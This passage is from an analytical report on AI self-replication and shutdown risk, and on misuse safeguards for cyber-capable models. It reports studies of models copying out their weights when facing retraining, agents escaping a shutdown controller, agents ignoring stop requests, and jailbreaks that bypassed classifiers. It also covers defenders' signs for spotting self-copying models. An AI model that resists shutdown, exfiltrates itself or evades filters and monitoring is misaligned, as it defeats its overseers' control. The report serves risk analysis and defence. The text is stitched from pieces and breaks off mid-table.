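The claim that survival and resources help with most goals goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. An agent that has to raise a company's profits over ten years cannot do so if someone turns it off after two, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off even if nobody taught it to value its own existence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this tendency by its common name, instrumental convergence. The name refers to how systems with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

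An AI agent has less reason to avoid shutdown when its task is short. An agent whose job ends in 20 minutes gains little from still running at the end of the day, and some of OpenAI's agents volunteered to crash their own runs because it helped the group. However, Air and colleagues point out that developers are training models to pursue goals over longer periods, which makes staying switched on more useful.

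A system could recognise that survival would help it achieve its goal and still not try to escape. Training may have given it limits that it respects even when they hinder its goal. Escape is also risky, because a system that tries and fails will probably be retrained or deleted. A system that expects to keep running under supervision may therefore achieve more by behaving well. The case for escape is strongest for a system that expects its developers to replace it soon or change its goals, because it has less to lose.

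A system that copies itself can still be shut down centrally unless each copy runs its own model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that no party has the authority to shut down all such copies at once. But defenders can still eliminate them gradually by removing copies faster than the system makes new ones.

The claim about machines has the most experimental support, although the experiments on copying used targets that were easy to enter.

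### METR's threat model and what has changed

METR named this danger "rogue replication" in November 2024, in a threat model that treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives its intended task and runs without anyone's authorisation. Besides making a copy, the agents must therefore keep finding computing power and avoiding removal.

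At that time nobody had published an experiment in which a model both broke into a machine and copied itself there. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), RepliBench concluded in April 2025 that leading models were not yet a credible replication threat but might become one within a few model generations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reached a similar conclusion that August. GPT-5 could then complete software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate, while the estimated threshold for autonomous replication was completing tasks that take weeks.

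If task length has since doubled every four months, the rate that Air and colleagues cite from METR, it would have reached about 30 hours by November 2026. That is most of a working week, much closer to the threshold but still below it. Task length is also a rough guide. Palisade's small model copied itself across three machines in under three hours, which suggests that copying through easy targets takes much less time than the threshold. The ability to work reliably for weeks matters more afterwards, when the copies have to buy or steal computing power and recover from losses. No experiment has tested that stage against people trying to remove the copies.

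### When would a population grow?

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model that ecologists use for animal populations. Suppose that *N* agents each try to add more agents, working separately. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* agents on average, and a share *μ* of the population disappears in the time an attempt takes. The expected change in that time is:

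change = *N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is smaller. If each success adds two agents and defenders remove 10% of the population per round, more than 5% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. The starting number doesn't affect whether the population grows, because additions and losses are both proportional to the population's size.

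In the second version of the model, all the agents cooperate on one shared attempt, and larger groups succeed more often because they can divide the search and pool what they find. A small group may therefore shrink while a large group of the same agents grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which 16 agents have a 10% chance of success and need 20% to keep their numbers steady. They assume that cooperation helps, with each doubling of the group removing about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, so the group needs about 463 agents before it starts to grow. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in groups of any size.

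The threshold of 463 agents is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on the benefit from cooperation. Doubling that parameter lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. Nobody has measured the parameter for this kind of task. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

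The model also predicts endless growth above the threshold, because it assumes that the agents never run out of machines and that a larger population is no easier to detect. Both assumptions favour the agents. A thousand copies leave more traces than ten, and once operators know what to look for, they should remove a larger share. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that losses could depend on population size, and they don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. The model is more useful for showing what to measure than for predicting how many copies there could be.

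### Have AI systems tried to copy themselves?

In tests, some AI systems have tried to copy themselves after researchers gave them a strong reason to. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues report that in tests it then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

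The difference between those rates is good evidence that a model can treat copying itself as a way to protect its current behaviour, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the model would have neither the documents nor the easy opportunity. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is reassuring about the models of that period, but less so about a system that behaves differently when it detects a possible test.

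*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the study closest to normal work. It tested 21 models, each in charge of an online service that ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations, and the instructions never mentioned copying. In the first, too many requests were arriving and the agent had to restore normal service. In the second, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available.

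The team counted a trial as overuse if the agent made more copies than the task required. In the second situation, the team also recorded whether the agent "escaped" by setting up a separate installation that the shutdown process did not control.

| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse when facing termination | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% | 10% |
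| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, and that survival pressure can override a model's safety training. The results show that a model can be able to copy itself without tending to do so uncontrollably. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every overload trial, but only Qwen made too many copies.

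The evidence for survival pressure is much weaker. Of the 13 model versions reported in the paper's main text, five overused more when facing termination, seven overused less and one never overused. The termination and overload tests also used different tasks. A cleaner comparison kept the overload task, forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, and then added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown. Without the warning, o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, and with it, in three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban perfectly, but Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials with or without the warning, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed perfectly.

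The agents' copying was also far from an escape across the internet. They could make a copy with a routine command on servers they already managed, and their instructions were to take whatever measures would keep the service going. A human administrator might have done the same. The closed models still ran on their developers' computers, so copying an agent that used one didn't copy the model's weights. The study is evidence that copying can be useful for an ordinary goal, and that some agents will work around a resource limit to reach it. It doesn't establish that any of them valued its own survival.

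*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability or tendency, and applied outside the laboratory. It called the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". It called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on replication pointed in opposite directions. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities. The later Palisade and Toronto experiments would strengthen the case that systems can replicate, but not the case that they tend to.

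None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never reach that standard for the most dangerous behaviour, because the most convincing test of whether a system would spread across the internet is to let it try. A lack of strong evidence is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for a risk that researchers can study safely.

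### Do agents stop when asked?

A system that would spread to avoid shutdown might first resist it in simpler ways, which are easier to test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked seven recent models to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any setting, at 11.7%.

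Removing the signature check raised Claude Fable 5's rate of apparent resistance from zero to 23% on one set of tasks. But the model also obeyed only one of 32 fake requests that researchers had hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a real request, obeyed 26 of them. Some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible caution about forged requests. This can't explain every case, because some agents carried on after confirming that the request was genuine.

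Many agents kept working without giving a reason. Those that gave one mostly said that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. An agent that puts its task ahead of an order to stop fits a mild form of the argument from usefulness. However, a stated reason may not be the real cause, and stopping one job is much less serious for a model than being deleted. The agents in the experiment also had nothing to gain by copying themselves.

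A system that spread would also have to use means its developers had forbidden, and there is more evidence of AI systems doing that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that Astra made these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The tests were simulated hacking exercises with the model's cyber filters off. Recognising that an attack would cause harm does not reliably stop a model from making it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people in simulations, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would hurt real people.

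Some models cheat on ordinary work more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete tasks in 25 scenarios, and puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 0.8% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unfortunately, it also lists several open-weight models, which anyone can copy, among the worst. A model that cheats on a task will not necessarily try to escape, so these rates are at most a sign of how readily a model uses unwanted methods.

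### What could stop the copies from lasting?

To copy itself, a closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards. Air and colleagues reply that the system might be able to spread without them, because it could rely on a smaller model that anyone can download, and such models are improving quickly.

But if the system's unwanted goal came from its training, the goal is in the weights, and a different model will not share it. The system would have to put its aims into written instructions, which a weaker model might not follow. In the Palisade chain, each copy passed the original instruction to the next, but that was one short task on a handful of machines. Even copies with identical weights may come to disagree as they encounter different situations. In July, one of OpenAI's agents talked another out of a plan. This is encouraging if copies can restrain each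 other, but less so if the copies that survive are those that restrain themselves least.

Hardware is a more immediate limit, since few publicly reachable servers have a suitable GPU. A system could run on more servers if it switched to a smaller model, but it would lose some of the hacking skill it needed to reach the next host.

Income looks like a smaller obstacle than one might expect. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, in tests in the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well on simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power but struggled more with installing themselves and keeping their access. It judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 has since done much better at installing a model, but no published experiment has tested keeping access for months. A population of copies that rented computing power would need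 a steady income, and one that stole it would keep losing machines as owners noticed.

Defenders might notice the copies fairly soon. Moving the weights involves very large file transfers, and running the model puts unusual demands on a GPU. Air and colleagues caution that both are routine at companies that work with AI, so the copies would be hardest to spot on the machines that suit them best. *Signals in the Noise* adds that a rogue AI agent would be a new kind of attacker that doesn't fit analysts' assumptions about human ones. In the incidents of 2026, Hugging Face found and removed OpenAI's agents within days, while some of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing for months. However, those agents were not trying to stay on the machines, and a lasting population would have to avoid notice every day on every machine it needs.

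Once someone noticed, network operators could repair the flaws the copies relied on and disconnect infected machines, and cloud companies could close accounts. In the simpler version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, doubling the share of copies lost per round doubles the success rate the population needs in order to grow. Defenders' tools would also improve every year, while the copies would keep the abilities they started with unless they could switch to newer models. Open-weight developers keep releasing newer models, so outdated abilities alone might not end the population. But with each switch, the copies would again face the problem of passing their goal on to the new model.

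These obstacles hinder a brief outbreak much less than long-term survival. A system could spread to hundreds of poorly secured machines and do serious damage before operators removed it. To escape permanently, it would have to stay ahead of many separate defenders for years, and nothing published so far comes close to demonstrating that.

### Releasing a self-spreading agent on purpose

A person could release a self-spreading agent even if the model were not misaligned, since the person would supply the goal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down. The term covers agents that someone releases deliberately, perhaps with a cryptocurrency wallet, and ordinary service agents that escape and replicate.

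Someone who releases a system deliberately avoids several of the obstacles. They can choose an open-weight model small enough to spread, train away its refusals, pay for the first machines and try again after a failure. They also don't have to hide the plan from a developer. Air and colleagues think that both criminals and state-backed groups have reasons to use such agents, including spying and evading sanctions. They also expect that groups with little money will soon be able to use them.

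Most criminals have a reason to hesitate, though, because they want money, and a program they cannot direct or recall may attract the police without earning them any. A state would also risk infecting its own networks. Deliberate release seems most attractive to someone who wants disruption for its own sake or wrongly believes they can keep control. A release can also cause a crisis that its author did not intend, as Robert Tappan Morris's worm did in 1988.

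Deliberate release seems more likely than escape to come first, because researchers have already shown that models will spread when told to, and no experiment has found a model spreading across the internet on its own initiative. The difference matters less after release, because if the agent keeps running after its creator loses control of it or goes to prison, defenders face the same problem as with a system that escaped by itself. Arresting the creator will not remove the copies.

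## What can AI developers do to prevent misuse?

Anyone using a closed model for an attack has to go through its developer, who can intervene at several points. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, run filters that block dangerous exchanges, ban accounts, and reserve the strongest hacking abilities for people they have vetted. Each measure sometimes fails, so developers combine them. When Claude Fable 5 was released to the public in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out every jailbreak, or way of getting past a model's safeguards.

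### Training models to refuse

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests, but its effect can be very uneven. Air and colleagues at Palisade reported refusal rates for one kind of attack in their self-replication experiments.

| Model | Round | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | First | 31 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 40 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | First | 59 | 19% |
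| GPT-5.4 | First | 82 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | First | 124 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Second | 114 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Third | 421 | 78% |

Qwen3.5-122B had the highest refusal rate in the table in one round and a refusal rate of zero in another. Its three rounds involved different vulnerabilities, but the task was equally harmful in each. Opus 4.6, by far the best at the task, refused in only a tenth of its runs.

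An attacker can also repeat a refused request. If a model refuses 62% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 91% chance that it accepts at least one of five. A model also cannot check what users tell it about themselves, which is how GTG-1002 could pass off its espionage as security testing.

### Filters that block requests

A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and can stop the main model from answering. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers added. When the classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice.

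Misuse is hard to prevent because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement | Block |
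| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow |

These classifiers do not cover general cryptocurrency crime, theft from wallets, or scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has other filters for some of the excluded activities but does not specify which.

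In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, much as OpenAI's filters had stopped GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. AISI made progress towards one in a short first session. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That test is fairly easy to pass because a developer can train its filters on known techniques, so AISI's quick progress is more informative about what a skilled attacker could do.

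Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 did not resume until 1 July.

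Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing, because less capable public models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

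The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to turn into a working attack, with these last two scored separately. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would rate 0 because every scanner detects it.

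This is a sensible way to measure how much extra help a single jailbreak gives attackers, but it has a weakness as an industry-wide standard because the comparison includes other companies' models. Each new public model with better hacking skills makes the next jailbreak look less serious, even if the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

### What false alarms cost defenders

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company reported at launch that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions.

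That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security. If 3% of sessions concerned security and the filters interrupted every one, the average would still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that during his first tests the filters sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker model. Under Anthropic's own categories, the filters should not have blocked that work.

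Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them because the work meant submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands and code. In a statement quoted by Willison, Hugging Face complained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

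Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do this because its business is hosting AI models. A hospital under attack would probably have neither the hardware nor the staff to set up a large model quickly. Willison argues that such restrictions may make people less safe overall. One incident can't settle whether that is true, because there are no comparable accounts of the attacks that filters prevent. But it does show that blocking can harm security as well as convenience, and that the harm falls on people when they most need help.

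### Monitoring and bans

A classifier has to decide within moments, but monitoring can take longer and look for patterns across many requests that seem harmless individually. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days for this purpose, including business customers' traffic. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy has hurt it with customers.

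The information investigators gain from a banned account can be more useful than the ban itself, which cuts off only that account. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used the records of its 832 banned accounts to extend its filters to cover the behaviour of the most worrying users. The company is also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many stages of an attack unattended.

Bans usually come late, because investigators can't detect misuse until it has started. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic stopped it. An attacker with stolen access keys can also switch to another key, and GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month. The study of 832 accounts counts bans but doesn't track whether the people behind the accounts came back under other names or switched to another company's AI, so the lasting effect of a ban is unknown.

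### Verified access for professionals

Much of what the filters block is the daily work of security professionals, so both companies relax the filters for people who prove who they are. Members of OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was shifting its emphasis from limiting what models can do to checking who uses them.

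By May, OpenAI had three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Everyone could use the model with standard safeguards, and verified defenders could use it with more precise safeguards. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for jobs such as authorised penetration testing. From June, vetted security companies could also build GPT-5.5 into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

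Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations qualify, with up to 75 users, and they need background checks and evidence of their work. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
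- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

Defense Access would cover the work Hugging Face was trying to do, but only for a team that had applied in advance, because a two-day wait is long during a break-in. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters will still block some permitted work. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

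### Project Glasswing

Verified access loosens the safeguards on a model that the public can already use. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

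Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. As of 22 May, the results for serious flaws were as follows.

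| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked reports were real, an impressive rate for a model's unaided judgement, though the model often overrated their severity. Only 14% of the disclosed flaws had a known patch. Many disclosures were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

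Companies that scanned their own code patched it much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. They could fix flaws without first persuading a volunteer to look at them, so in this case the speed of repair depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw.

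Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join the project. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier statement, since the company had doubled the team working on the safeguards in the month before launch and had outsiders test them. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in releasing the model and also decided when it was safe to do so.

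OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September with filters on, then released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security research, to a few approved customers on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restriction to concern that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen their attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards.

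Those 81 flaws were found about six months after Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos Preview. Some may be in newer code, but others were probably already there during that search and could only be found with a stronger model. Giving defenders a head start with one generation of models therefore doesn't protect software from attackers who use the next generation.

Withholding a model from release prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still attack somebody without being told to. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

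### Who gets the head start

The argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Attackers couldn't use those models to exploit flaws that defenders had already fixed, at least on updated machines. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. One patch from wolfSSL's makers can protect everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to Mythos Preview.

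One objection to selective access is that it lets a few companies choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, and that selective access also lets the companies make money from models they consider too dangerous for general sale. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the first Glasswing partners were mostly American. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, a rule Anthropic later relaxed.

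NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Ten days later, the export order cut off every foreign user at once, and when Mythos 5 returned, some US organisations got it first. Defenders outside the US can therefore lose access because of a US government decision unrelated to their conduct. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

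Unequal access to the most advanced AI tools does the least harm where many people use the same software, because they all get the same patches. It does more harm to an organisation with its own programs and a badly arranged network, because patches to shared software such as Firefox don't fix those. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

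Since August, Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by offering the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws, a suggested patch or an alert. Users can't give the model other instructions, and in Claude Security a person must approve every patch. A list of flaws could still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which addresses the shortage of people to repair flaws more directly than another model would.

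### What the open-weight lag buys

Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that still applies when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Willison overstates slightly in writing that Chinese open-weight models appear to have none of the restrictions that hampered Hugging Face. Qwen models did refuse requests in Palisade's tests, though further training can remove such refusals.

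Developers of closed models can try to slow the spread of their models' capabilities. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, which is the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic fears that distillation would produce models that are nearly as capable but lack equivalent safeguards. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American labs before long.

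AISI and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill four to seven months after the best closed ones. In October, GLM-5.3 matched the overall score of the best closed models from around the start of Project Glasswing, but it was still behind newer closed models at exploiting flaws. The restrictions on Mythos Preview therefore kept some of its skills from the public for about half a year, and perhaps kept the hardest ones from the public for longer.

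A delay of half a year is enough to find a flaw in widely used software, report it and write a patch. The industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears. But half a year is too short for everyone to become secure. The organisations in Verizon's study took almost eight months to correct half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions. The delay is most valuable to those who use it to make repairs. By the time it ends, closed developers will usually have a stronger model, and a new delay will begin for that model's skills.

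## What protects networks and wallets?

Most network defences work the same way against a person, a criminal's AI agent and a model that nobody told to attack, and most are old. On 8 October 2026, security agencies from seven countries published advice on Chinese state-linked hackers who combine automated scanning with hands-on intrusion. The advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), names eight vulnerabilities. The newest has a catalogue number from 2023, so organisations had had years to fix them all. The agencies recommend switching off unused services, requiring more than a password at login and installing patches promptly.

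### Obstacles at each stage of an intrusion

| Defence | Stage at which it helps | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off unused services | Survey and delivery | It cannot cover what has to stay online, such as a public website |
| Human review of code | Delivery, when the attack arrives inside a program | Two flaws in the programming language PHP survived for over a decade |
| Fast patching | Breach | Attackers tried the PHP flaws four days before the patch came out |
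| Strong authentication | Breach with a stolen password; lateral movement | Intruders reached the login secrets of a European government body |
| Divided networks and least privilege | Lateral movement | Hackers at Binance used an internal AI tool to reach two developers' systems |
| Monitoring | Every stage, but mostly after the breach | Some companies that Anthropic's agents broke into noticed nothing |

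Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. The rule also applies to workplace AI tools, such as the one the hackers used at Binance.

Obstacles protect a network much better when somebody is watching it. Suppose an intruder has to get past four obstacles, and each stops him half the time. A single attempt then has a 1 in 16 chance of success. A person might give up, but an AI agent can keep trying with little effort, and 20 independent attempts would give it a 72% chance of getting through. If defenders notice the agent and remove it after five attempts, its chance falls to 28%. Patching helps even when nobody is watching, because an exploit for a repaired flaw fails every time.

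Strong authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. That would have stopped some of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases, who often used stolen passwords. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes attackers who showed signs of using an AI agent and who obtained scrambled passwords and the secrets that generate such codes from a European government body. Anyone with those secrets can produce valid codes. A physical security key is safer in this respect because the server stores nothing that would let a thief log in.

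Human review can stop malicious code submitted to a program, as when a maintainer rejected Mythos 5's contribution in July. It is less reliable at catching accidental mistakes in old code, because nobody has a particular reason to reread it.

### What would give a self-copying model away

A model that copies itself leaves larger traces than an ordinary worm. The larger model in Palisade's experiments has about 119 gigabytes of weights. Moving them takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The copy then occupies a GPU's memory and keeps the GPU busy with work that the machine's owner did not start.

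An owner who knows what a machine is for can notice both signs. If a hospital's scan-processing server sends 119 gigabytes abroad at night, something is wrong. At a company that develops AI, the same transfer might be an engineer moving a model to a new server, since staff there download open weights, copy them between machines and run them at all hours. An agent can also fetch public weights from Hugging Face, as some of Palisade's did, so the infected machine never has to send out a large file.

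Cloud providers see many customers at once, which helps them spot unusual behaviour but also multiplies false alarms. For example, a provider might have 100,000 GPU servers, ten of which run a rogue copy of an AI system. If an alarm caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would face about 1,000 false alerts and nine real ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be worth acting on.

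Combining signs would help providers detect a self-copying AI. A server that receives a large file, starts a model and then begins probing strangers' networks is much more suspicious than one that does only the first two. The provider can also ask the customer, who will usually know whether the work is theirs. If it is not, the provider can disconnect the server, keep a copy for investigators and warn other providers. Identity checks and limits on how many GPUs a new account may rent would make it harder for an AI copy to rent servers itself. Neither would stop an AI copy that uses a real customer's stolen account.

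Network operators usually can't read encrypted traffic, but they can see how much data moves and where it goes. A company can allow its servers to contact only approved addresses, which would block most large transfers to unfamiliar ones. For household devices like TV boxes, the internet provider may be the only one able to notice such a transfer.

Defenders have sometimes stopped a worm everywhere at once. In 2017 the researcher Marcus Hutchins halted most of WannaCry's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it attacked. Defenders could similarly stop an AI worm whose copies share a model on a few machines, but if each copy carried its own model weights, they would have to find the copies one by one. The Palisade and Toronto experiments used undefended networks, so they don't measure how long that would take.

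### Protecting cryptocurrency

Thieves can go after individual wallets, exchanges or smart contracts, and no single defence covers all three.

| Defence | Wallets | Exchanges | Smart contracts | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline keys | Yes | Partly | No | Coldcard, 2026 |
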